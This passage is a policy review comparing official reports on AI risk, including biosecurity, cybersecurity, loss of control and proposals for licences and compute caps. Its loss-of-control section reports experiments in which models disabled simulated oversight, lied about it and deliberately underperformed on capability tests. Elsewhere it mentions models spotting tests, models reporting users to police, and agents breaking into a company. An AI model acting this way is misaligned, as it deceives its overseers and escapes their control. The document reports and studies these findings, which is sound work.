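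The toxin result matters because a redesigned toxin may not resemble anything on the lists of dangerous sequences that many DNA companies use to screen orders. A designer without a well-equipped laboratory can order DNA from such a company. The committee called for more research on screening methods, including ones that use AI, before anyone relied on screening as the main control point.

The committee recommended an "if-then" monitoring strategy, in which officials decide in advance how to respond to particular developments. It treated new datasets as the earliest warning, since a model cannot learn from data that nobody has collected. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on a public database of about 200,000 known structures. Under this strategy, if researchers establish how a virus's genetic sequence relates to its virulence, officials should test whether AI models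 can predict or design virulence. If a model can infer from sequences how a pathogen spreads, they should watch for attempts to modify existing pathogens. If a model could "predictably" generate a new virus able to copy itself, they should assess the risk of a weapon.

The committee gave this job to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department testing body since renamed. Unlike the 1976 recombinant DNA rules, an if-then strategy starts with loose rules and tightens them, so it depends on someone noticing each trigger in time.

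The other six recommendations are mostly about benefits:

- Agencies that fund research should keep studying infectious agents and build networks to detect outbreaks.
- The health and defence departments should pay for AI methods of designing vaccines and drugs.
- Those departments and the Energy Department should set up a partnership with industry that can start work at once in an emergency, on the model of the government's COVID-19 vaccine programme.
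- Research funders should create public biological datasets fit for training AI, and advanced AI tools to go with them.
- Agencies that hold biological databases should treat them as strategic assets and maintain their quality.
- A federal pilot programme that gives researchers access to AI resources should explore central stores of training data.

These recommendations are far easier to act on than the jobs committee's, because nearly every one names a department or a programme. But the committee reassured readers about new viruses largely because the data needed to design them were missing, and then urged the government to produce and publish more and better biological data. The members recognised this tension and suggested that a "risk-benefit assessment may be useful" in balancing the research against its misuse. They did not say which datasets should stay private, which an agency would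 have to decide.

Newer work has made part of the table out of date. Scientists have used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, this raised concern that a similar approach might work for small viruses with pandemic potential. The same paper describes models that are increasingly able to predict which hosts a virus can infect and what its mutations do, questions that used to require animal experiments. So the "no" in the last row no longer holds for every kind of virus, and the middle row is less reassuring than it was. The last of the committee's triggers has been met or nearly met, depending on how strictly one reads "predictably".

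The finding about laboratories has held up better. AI-generated designs still need physical synthesis and testing to show whether they work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains. But the technology is changing. *From capability uplift to capability governance* describes a shift from separate design tools toward integrated systems, and argues that the risk comes from the connections among models, agents, automated laboratories and companies that make DNA. The committee had warned that automated laboratories might one day ease the bottleneck of physical synthesis and testing. If so, its decision to leave out general-purpose AI looks like a more serious omission now than in 2024, because a general-purpose agent is a natural candidate to connect the other parts.

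### Machines whose failure can injure people

Kearney's list of the Academies' work omits a third consensus study from 2025, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*. The study covers AI in systems such as vehicles, where a mistake can injure or kill. Machine learning developers usually report a system's average accuracy over a large set of test cases. The study's central point is that high average accuracy does not establish safety.

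Suppose, for example, that a car's camera software classifies 99.9 percent of 100,000 test images correctly, which means it makes 100 mistakes. If the set contains exactly 100 images of pedestrians on a wet road at night, the software could have misclassified every one of them and still scored 99.9 percent. The average gives each image equal weight, but the harm from a mistake depends on which image it is. The test images also may not resemble the streets where the car is sold.

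More testing is of limited help because serious failures are meant to be rare. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of operation without a failure, under conditions that match real use. If they then change the software, they can't assume that the old hours still count. Safety engineers therefore look at the whole machine as well as its parts. A camera that sometimes misses a pedestrian may be tolerable in a car with a separate radar that applies the brakes, provided the two don't fail in the same conditions.

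The study sets out a research agenda for designing and testing such systems, mainly for scientists and their funders. It will not settle whether a regulator should allow a particular car on the road this year. But the point applies well beyond cars. A chatbot that refuses 99.9 percent of dangerous requests may still answer one phrased in an unusual way, and an attacker can keep rephrasing until he finds it.

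### Cyberattack and defence

The most recent of the four reports, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), was privately funded. It came from an Academies programme for urgent questions, which the Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund supports. The programme engaged three experts: Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, Paul England, formerly of Microsoft, and Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their task was to identify steps that governments and private organisations might take. The report is a rapid expert consultation, a format that doesn't include recommendations, so they worded much of their advice as description, using phrases such as "will need to" and "may help".

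They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. Attackers already have an advantage because they need to find only one way in, while defenders have to guard every machine and account at all times. AI adds to this advantage because the attacker's work is easier to speed up. With AI, searching for flaws, writing code to exploit them and composing deceptive messages all take fewer steps, and less skilled people can do them. Defenders have to check which alarms are real, agree on a response across several teams, and install repairs without breaking anything the organisation needs. AI helps with each of these tasks, but people still have to coordinate them.

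The report also found no widely accepted way to measure how good AI systems are at attack or defence, or to track how that changes. It attributes this partly to generative AI's lack of clear guarantees about its behaviour, which means even experts can only estimate how likely a given output is. The study of safety-critical machines raised the same difficulty, but here an intelligent opponent is deliberately looking for the rare failure.

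Three measures might help temporarily: controlling access to the most advanced models, restricting exports of AI hardware, and limiting the distribution of models. According to the report, none of them is likely to last, because similar abilities spread through models that anyone can download, some of them made abroad. While the report was being written, Anthropic, an AI company, tried the first measure by initially restricting the release of its Claude Mythos model because of what the model could do. Bliss discussed the case in Arizona State University's *AI is a cybersecurity problem* (2026). She said that limiting releases was "not sufficient" and that building systems that withstand attack was much more important.

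Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) presents a hopeful long-run outlook. Most organisations now check their security from time to time. AI could let them do it continuously, with programs that look for flaws, repair them, prove mathematically that critical code behaves as intended, and watch for intruders, using one up-to-date picture of the network. Defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do, so they would have an advantage that attackers could not easily copy. England explained that the main task for policymakers and practitioners is to "shorten the interval" between the period of higher risk and this better one.

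What that requires depends on who is reading:

- Governments would have to change incentives, work with industry on shared standards and ways of testing AI, and pay for research. The authors point to the early internet, when companies connected everything first and took security seriously only after large break-ins had led to reporting rules, regulation and insurance.
- Software makers would have to ship code with fewer flaws and repair it faster.
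- Operators of hospitals, power grids, banks and other networks would have to raise their ordinary standards of security, respond more quickly and share what they learn about threats. They would also have to protect the AI tools they install, since an attacker can corrupt the data that a model learns from or feed it misleading inputs.

The near-term part of this argument is stronger than the long-term part. The explanation for why attack compresses more easily than defence fits how security teams work. The later advantage to defenders is a forecast, and it holds only "provided that sustained investment and coordination occur". Without an accepted measure of the balance between attack and defence, nobody could say with confidence when it had shifted, so measurement is the most urgent item in the consultation, ahead of any particular defence.

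Bliss wants rapid assessments like this one to run continuously and to cover health care, banking, travel and AI's broader effects on society. Before the consultation came out, the Academies had begun separate, narrower work on protecting AI systems from attack. They held an event on the subject in April at the request of the National Science Foundation, with speakers from Microsoft, Meta and other companies, according to the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems*. The event will inform the planned issue paper on research priorities.

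### The Royal Society and AI in science

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, has mostly examined AI as a tool for researchers. In June 2024 it held a two-day forum in London with the US National Academy of Sciences. The National Academy's summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, first describes benefits, from predicting the shapes of proteins to forecasting the weather. It then covers AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, unnoticed biases, and results that other scientists cannot reproduce. The two academies urged developers and users to engage with the technology responsibly. They had not designed the meeting to produce conclusions or recommendations, and the summary attributes its views to the speakers.

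The forum therefore adds little to the advice on AI risk, but it does show that the American academies have looked at automation in research. The climate scientist Tapio Schneider told the forum that science is a loop in which researchers build a model, use it to plan an experiment, and revise the model with the results. AI can already speed up much of that loop and might one day run all of it. The National Academies had examined that possibility in a 2022 report. The examples at the forum came from sciences such as chemistry, astronomy and climate research.

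### What the reports leave out

The two largest gaps are loss of control and the automation of AI research. The three reports on Kearney's list discuss related topics but assess neither of these.

None of the three studies lists loss of control among its main findings, and nobody asked the groups that wrote them about it. Each group mostly assumed that a person would be in charge. Announcing the jobs study, Brynjolfsson called AI powerful but added that "it is still a tool to be directed by humans", as Blatt quotes him. His committee wanted research on alignment, which makes sense only if systems might fail to follow human intentions, but it did not estimate how likely such failures were or how bad they could be. In the biology study, the danger comes from a person who deliberately uses AI to cause harm.

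The cybersecurity report came closest. It described systems that act with growing autonomy and warned that errors can spread through automated work before anyone steps in. But its statement of task divided the subject into AI as a tool for attack, a tool for defence, and a target. The break-in at Hugging Face later that summer fits none of these headings well, because OpenAI's agents were not the tool of a human attacker.

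The automation of AI research is also missing. The jobs committee's summary attributed the pace of progress to investment, larger datasets, shared models and the efforts of companies, and did not mention AI systems that help to build better ones. The committee expected AI to speed up scientific discovery, but treated this as a source of economic growth. If AI begins to do a large share of AI research, progress could outpace the surveys that the jobs committee wanted and the triggers that the biology committee proposed. The period in which attackers have the advantage might also get shorter or longer, and the consultation gives no way to tell which.

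There are smaller gaps as well:

- **Duties of developers.** All seven of the biology committee's recommendations address federal bodies, and none tells an AI company what to test before it releases a model or when to hold one back. The jobs committee proposed rules to encourage openness about training data, which is a different matter. The cybersecurity authors discussed controlled access but could not formally recommend it.
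- **General-purpose models in biology.** The biology committee covered specialised tools and left chatbots to others, so the Academies have not yet assessed how much a general model helps someone who lacks training.
- **Priorities.** No report compares one danger with another. An official with money for only one programme could not learn from them whether to spend it on screening DNA orders, repairing software or retraining workers.

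## What other official reviews of AI risk have recommended

Governments have also commissioned reviews of AI risk from bodies other than the National Academies. In some, experts only assess the evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how developers try to prevent it. In others, experts recommend policy. The difference matters when quoting them, because a review can describe a safeguard without recommending it.

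### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, gives an account of the science of advanced AI and makes no policy recommendations. Governments had asked for a shared account at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The listed nominating countries include China but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the text.

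They covered general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and only the risks that arise from the most capable of those systems. The 2025 edition had also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The writers sorted the remaining risks into three groups:

- malicious use, in which people use AI for fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattack, or making biological and chemical weapons
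- malfunctions, which range from ordinary mistakes to loss of control
- systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI even when it works as intended, such as lost jobs and weaker human judgement

The evidence on misuse is strongest for crimes that already happen. Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, although nobody has systematic figures on how common they are. In experiments, AI-generated text changed people's beliefs as effectively as text written by humans, but the writers found that manipulation was not yet widespread in real life. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The writers could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from this ability. Four months later, the Academies' cybersecurity report predicted that attackers would gain more in the near term.

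On biological weapons, the writers reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help. The writers also found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back. Unlike the Academies' biology committee, they considered general-purpose models.

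The most common malfunction is that systems do well on tests but worse in use. Leading models can pass medical exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Such errors are more serious in agents because agents act directly, often before anyone has reviewed the action.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as occurring only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability harmfully. People would also have to deploy them where they had the opportunity to do so.

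Researchers have seen early signs of both the ability and the tendency in laboratories. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

A simpler experiment shows how a system can learn the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Its training scores could not have revealed the problem, because an agent seeking that place would have earned the same reward as one seeking the coin.

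The opportunity depends on the importance of the equipment a system works with, what else it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Developers and their customers can change these much more easily than a model's tendencies. A customer service chatbot with no access to cloud computers cannot copy itself onto them, whatever it has learned.

The review concluded that current systems did not have the abilities needed for loss of control. AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Experts disagreed widely about the future. Some thought human extinction was a plausible outcome, while others expected that AI would never become capable enough to escape human control or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

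The report's evidence stopped in December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel later cited a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, agents would have been completing tasks of between 80 minutes and nearly three hours by October 2026. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company rather than a simulated one. People stopped them, so the incident did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, but it makes the laboratory results harder to dismiss.

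### How developers manage the risks

Bengio and colleagues describe risk management as a cycle of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and assigning responsibility for them. A developer worried about cyberattacks might start with threat modelling, which means working out step by step how a criminal could use its model. It would then hire a red team to play the attacker and look for ways past the safeguards. If the model proved too capable, the developer could restrict access to vetted customers. After release it would monitor use, report incidents and apply what it learned to the next round of threat modelling.

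In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents that set out how they would manage the risks of their most capable models. Most of these documents use the if-then approach that the Academies' biology committee recommended to the government. If a model reaches a specified level of ability, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

The levels differ between companies. In the versions examined, OpenAI required safeguards and security controls for a model it rated "High", while Meta ruled out releasing a model with the same rating. The aviation and nuclear industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk, but few AI companies do. There is no standard outside audit, so readers have to rely mostly on a company's own account of whether it kept its commitments.

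Because every safeguard sometimes fails, the review describes "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers of protection, as in a car with both a camera and a radar. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90 percent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only one request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the wording that gets past one also gets past the others, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

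### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. The panel's mandate is to document scientific agreement and disagreement while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and it excludes military AI.

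The panel covers much more ground than Bengio and colleagues. It found that AI still serves most of the world's languages badly, sometimes dangerously. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images made into sexualised fakes. The panel also describes benefits. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness, and the screening worked because clinics were already in place to treat the people it identified.

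Power over AI is concentrated. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 percent. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models in 2025. Those firms also design most of the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

The panel was more worried about control than Bengio and colleagues had been in February. It found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking and that agents have already violated instructions. It also pointed to AI's growing part in AI research, which the Academies' reports largely leave out. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. Developers reportedly use AI to write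 75 percent of their new code. The panel noted that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make loss of control more likely.

The two assessments are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the panel, two other members advised him on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. A claim that appears in both may therefore rest on the same studies, which are worth checking before counting it as confirmed twice.

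### Where the UN panel's experts disagree

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets out disagreements about the economy more fully than any others. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, but Danish studies found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

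Growth forecasts differ even more. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. Others expect national output to be 5 to 7 percent higher after a similar period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from about 60 percent toward zero.

In a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, most of the disagreement was among people who had been asked to assume the same rate of AI progress but differed over how labour markets would respond. Better forecasts of AI itself would therefore not settle the disagreement. Weak results so far are also poor evidence against large effects later, because firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work before a new technology raises output. Factories, for example, had electricity for decades before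 it made them clearly more productive.

The panel does not describe a similar split over loss of control, even though Bengio and colleagues had found that experts disagree greatly about it. Its list of important gaps in the evidence also omits the subject. The members broadly agreed with the report, but none had to endorse every point, and readers cannot tell who doubted which findings. A government would learn more about how contested the danger is from the February report.

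The panel also strays from its mandate in places by giving policy advice. It states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and it calls a permanent forum at the United Nations a promising option. Both ideas may be sound, but the second would give more work to the United Nations, which set up the panel.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of experts describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to gather and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious danger.

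Schelling's panel faced the same choice over carbon dioxide in 1980 and advised waiting, because it expected knowledge to grow faster than the problem. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this will happen with AI:

- Researchers usually cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.
- Developers keep much of what they know about their models private.
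- Competition rewards a company for releasing a model early, and the harm from a bad release often falls on other people.
- Major laws take years to write, while the best models improve from month to month.

Some of these problems need new science, but a legislature could make companies disclose more within the time it takes to pass a law.

The dilemma is also milder for some measures than for others. If a rule requiring companies to report accidents turns out to be useless, a government can repeal it, and the rule will have produced evidence in the meantime. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can never take them back. Governments can reasonably ask for less proof before adopting a rule that imposes little burden and can be undone, and worry more about delay when the harm would be permanent.

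### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the 2018 defence act and asked it how the United States should develop AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, led the 15-member commission. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. One of these executives, Eric Horvitz, had organised the Asilomar meeting on AI.

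The commission's main fear in its final report of March 2021 was that China would overtake the United States. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips, partly by working with allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. It also recommended that a council led by the vice president direct technology strategy.

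The commission recommended that agencies test their AI systems more thoroughly and publish assessments of those that affected Americans' rights. It also wanted the United States to state that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and wrote little about losing control of AI systems.

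The commission addressed nearly all of this advice to the government, which was natural in 2021. ChatGPT would not be released for another 20 months, and the commission was thinking mainly about AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would buy and use. It did not design rules for companies selling powerful general-purpose models to the public.

### The Gladstone action plan

The State Department paid for a very different review. Gladstone AI, a small AI safety company, began the project in October 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presented the results in February 2024. The report is official only in that a government agency commissioned it. A notice in it states that its views do not reflect those of the department or the US government.

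The authors were concerned above all about the use of advanced AI as a weapon and about loss of control. They consulted some 200 people, including officials in three countries, cloud providers and contacts at the leading AI laboratories. According to Claims Journal (2024), their plan has four steps:

1. Put interim safeguards in place, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
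2. Use the time gained to set up basic oversight and build up the government's expertise.
3. Pass laws on the development and use of AI, with a new federal agency to enforce them.
4. Extend the system to other countries.

The forum post *AI Safety Action Plan* notes that the last step could include treaties to create an international regulator.

The most controversial proposals concern training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A company would need the new agency's permission to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, and again to release it. Training with more than a second, higher amount would be illegal. The authors suggested, as an example, that the agency could set this cap just above the amount used for the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. They also urged officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models'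 weights.

These measures are far stronger than any proposed in the other reviews here, and they did not need a committee's approval. The three authors heard from 200 people but decided themselves what to recommend. Nobody from a cloud company or an AI laboratory had to agree to the cap or put an objection on record. This made a clear and detailed plan possible, but it also means Congress cannot learn from the plan how many experts would support it.

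### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024 four senators, led by Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy after holding nine forums with researchers, executives, union leaders and campaigners. They endorsed the commission's figure of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. On risk, they mostly referred questions to Senate committees, asking them to consider rules based on what an AI system can do and to work out when the law should require testing before release. They left licensing and compute limits undecided.

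### The California working group

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. He objected that a model's danger could not be judged by its size and cost. He then asked for advice on how to regulate frontier models from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

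The group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and its final report that June. It took no position on any particular bill. It mainly advised making companies reveal more about their models and giving outsiders ways to check what they reveal.

- Transparency: developers should disclose how they acquire training data, what safety and security measures they use, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards.
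- Third-party evaluation: people who do not work for the developer should test its models and safeguards. The group wanted legal protection for researchers who do this in good faith, because a company's terms of use may otherwise let it shut their accounts or sue them.
- Incident reporting: developers should have to report certain kinds of harm to the government, while users and others could report voluntarily. The group suggested starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it as officials gained experience.
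- Whistleblower protection: the law should protect workers who report serious dangers. The group raised the possibility of covering conduct that breaks no law, such as ignoring the company's own safety policy.

Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. A company may disclose only its best results, so outsiders need to test the model themselves. Tests miss some failures, which incident reports can reveal after release. A company could also hide what it knows, and only its staff could then report it. This had happened in the tobacco industry, whose own researchers knew about the dangers of smoking long before the companies admitted them.

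California later made parts of this advice law. The approach's weakness is that none of the four measures stops a release. A developer could report that its model was dangerous, let outsiders confirm it, and sell the model anyway, unless another law gave the state grounds to act.

### The recommendations side by side

The table lists who would have to act on each recommendation. A dash means the recommendation is not among that review's main proposals. The last column lists practices that Bengio and colleagues describe but do not recommend.

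| Recommendation | National security commission, 2021 | Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Senate roadmap, 2024 | California group, 2025 | Described by Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More public money for research | Government | Government, for safety | Government | – | – |
| Export controls | Government | Government | Government, to consider | – | – |
| Testing before use or release | Government, on its own systems | Developer | Government, to decide when to require it | Developer, by disclosing its tests | Developer |
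| Third-party evaluation | – | – | Government, by supporting audit standards | Developer, with legal protection from government | Developer |
| Disclosure of safety practices | Government, on its own systems | Developer, to the new agency | – | Developer, to the public | Developer |
| Incident reporting | – | – | – | Developer | Developer |
| Whistleblower protection | – | – | – | Government | Government |
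| Licences for frontier models | – | Developer and new agency | – | – | – |
| Legal cap on training compute | – | Developer and new agency | – | – | – |

Testing is the only recommendation that appears in every column, but the reviewers meant different things by it. The commission wanted the armed forces to know that a system worked before they relied on it. Harris and colleagues wanted a company to satisfy a regulator before it could release a model. The California group asked companies to tell the public what tests they had run. An official who accepts the recommendation to test would still have to choose among these three quite different policies.

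Between 2021 and 2025, the recommendations also shifted most of the work from the government to developers. Companies had meanwhile released general-purpose models to hundreds of millions of people, so rules for government purchases no longer covered most of the risk.

### Why they disagree about licences and compute limits

Only the Gladstone plan, by Harris and colleagues, proposed licences and a cap on training runs. The reviewers disagreed partly because they feared different things. For a commission worried about competition from China, a cap on American training runs would have helped China. The Gladstone plan treated an uncontrolled race as itself the danger, which made the time gained by slowing down valuable. Export controls suited both positions, since they slow a competitor without stopping work at home.

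The reviews also advised governments with different powers. California cannot negotiate a treaty or run export controls, and a strict state licence might drive developers elsewhere. The Gladstone report could assume a federal agency and, later, foreign partners. Any country that adopts a cap by itself bears the whole burden, and the report tried to solve this by extending the system abroad in its final step.

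Another disagreement is about whether compute measures danger well enough. Its advantage is that a regulator can estimate it before training. Engineers multiply the number of adjustable values in a model by the number of words or word fragments it learns from, and by six. A model with a trillion values that learns from 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, just under the limit in the bill that Newsom vetoed. With 20 trillion fragments, it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ and exceeds the limit. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so a government that wants to intervene before training has few alternatives to compute.

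But the number becomes a worse guide as methods improve. If a better technique halves the compute needed, a developer can get the abilities of the larger model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations and stay well below the limit. Bengio and colleagues also point out that models now gain ability by doing more computing each time they answer a question, which a limit on training does not count. An agency could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more and more companies whose models were harmless.

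The California group accepted compute as one way to decide which developers should have extra duties, preferably combined with other measures. Compute is easier to defend for that purpose than as a cap, because a reporting rule that applies to a harmless model only creates paperwork for its developer, while a cap would stop anyone from building it.

Rules based on a model's abilities, which the senators favoured, avoid this problem but depend on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model performs below its real ability in a test, its developer could escape rules it ought to follow. Compute at least does not depend on how the model behaves during a test.

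The question underlying these technical arguments is who bears the burden of proof. Under a licence, a developer must show that its model is safe enough before proceeding. Under disclosure rules, it may proceed unless someone else shows that the model is dangerous. Both are difficult to show given the state of the science. Bengio and colleagues found that nobody can yet give firm numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A licensing agency that insisted on such assurances would have to refuse every developer. If it accepted much less, the licence might be little more than a formality. A licensing proposal is therefore incomplete until it states what evidence would be enough, and this matters more than the exact compute threshold.

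The reviews disagree about publishing model weights. The Gladstone report treats publication mainly as a security problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape", because developers in poorer countries can adapt such models to local crops, clinics and languages without depending on a foreign company. It also acknowledges that a developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once a model is public. A ban would most hurt people who had no part in creating the risk, but a harmful release could affect every country, including those that had banned publication.

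## Deciding whether a further study is worth asking for

Anyone who asks for another study of AI risk has to show what it would add to the reviews governments already have. The case for another study is that experts still disagree widely, companies keep evidence to themselves, and Congress has no shared account of the facts.

### What experts still disagree about

The best recent measure of expert disagreement is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of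 harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody added new safeguards and then assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new safeguards are adopted. The two highest were AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 percent, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21 percent. With pragmatic safeguards, the estimates for both fell to 12 percent, but five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

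In these estimates, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a large enough wave of AI-enabled fraud would count. The experts specialized in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than others in the field. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher odds than forecasters with good records do. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments was between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though at least one tournament counted only events that killed some 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures record what experts believe, not how often such events happen.

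When deciding whether to commission a study, the experts' disagreement matters more than their average estimates. The experts mostly expected substantial harm, but they differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. An average can hide this disagreement, since a panel averages 21 percent if every member says 21 percent, but also if a quarter of them say 69 percent and the rest say 5 percent.

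The survey's participants still disagreed after three rounds of reading one another's reasons. A consensus committee might come closer to agreement because its members argue face to face, though they would lose the protection of anonymity and might defer to their most famous colleague. The survey covered what could go wrong and who should deal with it, but not which safeguards would work or what they would cost. A new study would be most useful on those last two questions.

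The experts disagreed about who is most exposed to AI risks, which better evidence could resolve. They also disagreed about who should be responsible for those risks, which no committee can settle because the answer depends largely on values.

### Evidence that companies hold

Egan, Michaels and Withers call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The government has the duty to protect national security, but AI companies know the most about how their models work. They share information mostly voluntarily, and what they share varies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers early access to their main models, while Google took more than a month after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a full safety evaluation.

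Openness can also hurt a company. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take the initiative, often tried to tell the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. The company drew criticism, although several rival models sometimes did the same in later tests. According to Egan and colleagues, lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, and their colleagues found a similar problem with the automation of AI research. Much of the best information stays inside the companies, and the law requires them to disclose very little of it.

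People draw opposite conclusions from what the companies say. In September 2026, several of their leaders called for a slower pace of development. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, also notes that industries rarely warn about their own products, but concludes from this that the debate over whether government needs to act "should be over".

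An outside committee that saw the companies' evidence could tell Congress which of them was closer to the truth. The encryption committee did something similar in 1996, when its members with security clearances reported that the secret details did not change the general argument. But a committee that saw only what the companies had already published would add little.

### A Congress without agreed facts

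When Congress returned from recess on 14 September 2026, the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race to China, while Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, and others on his side preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* adds that AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is split among committees that rarely act together.

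The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut". Late in the month, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) still found little agreement on what to do.

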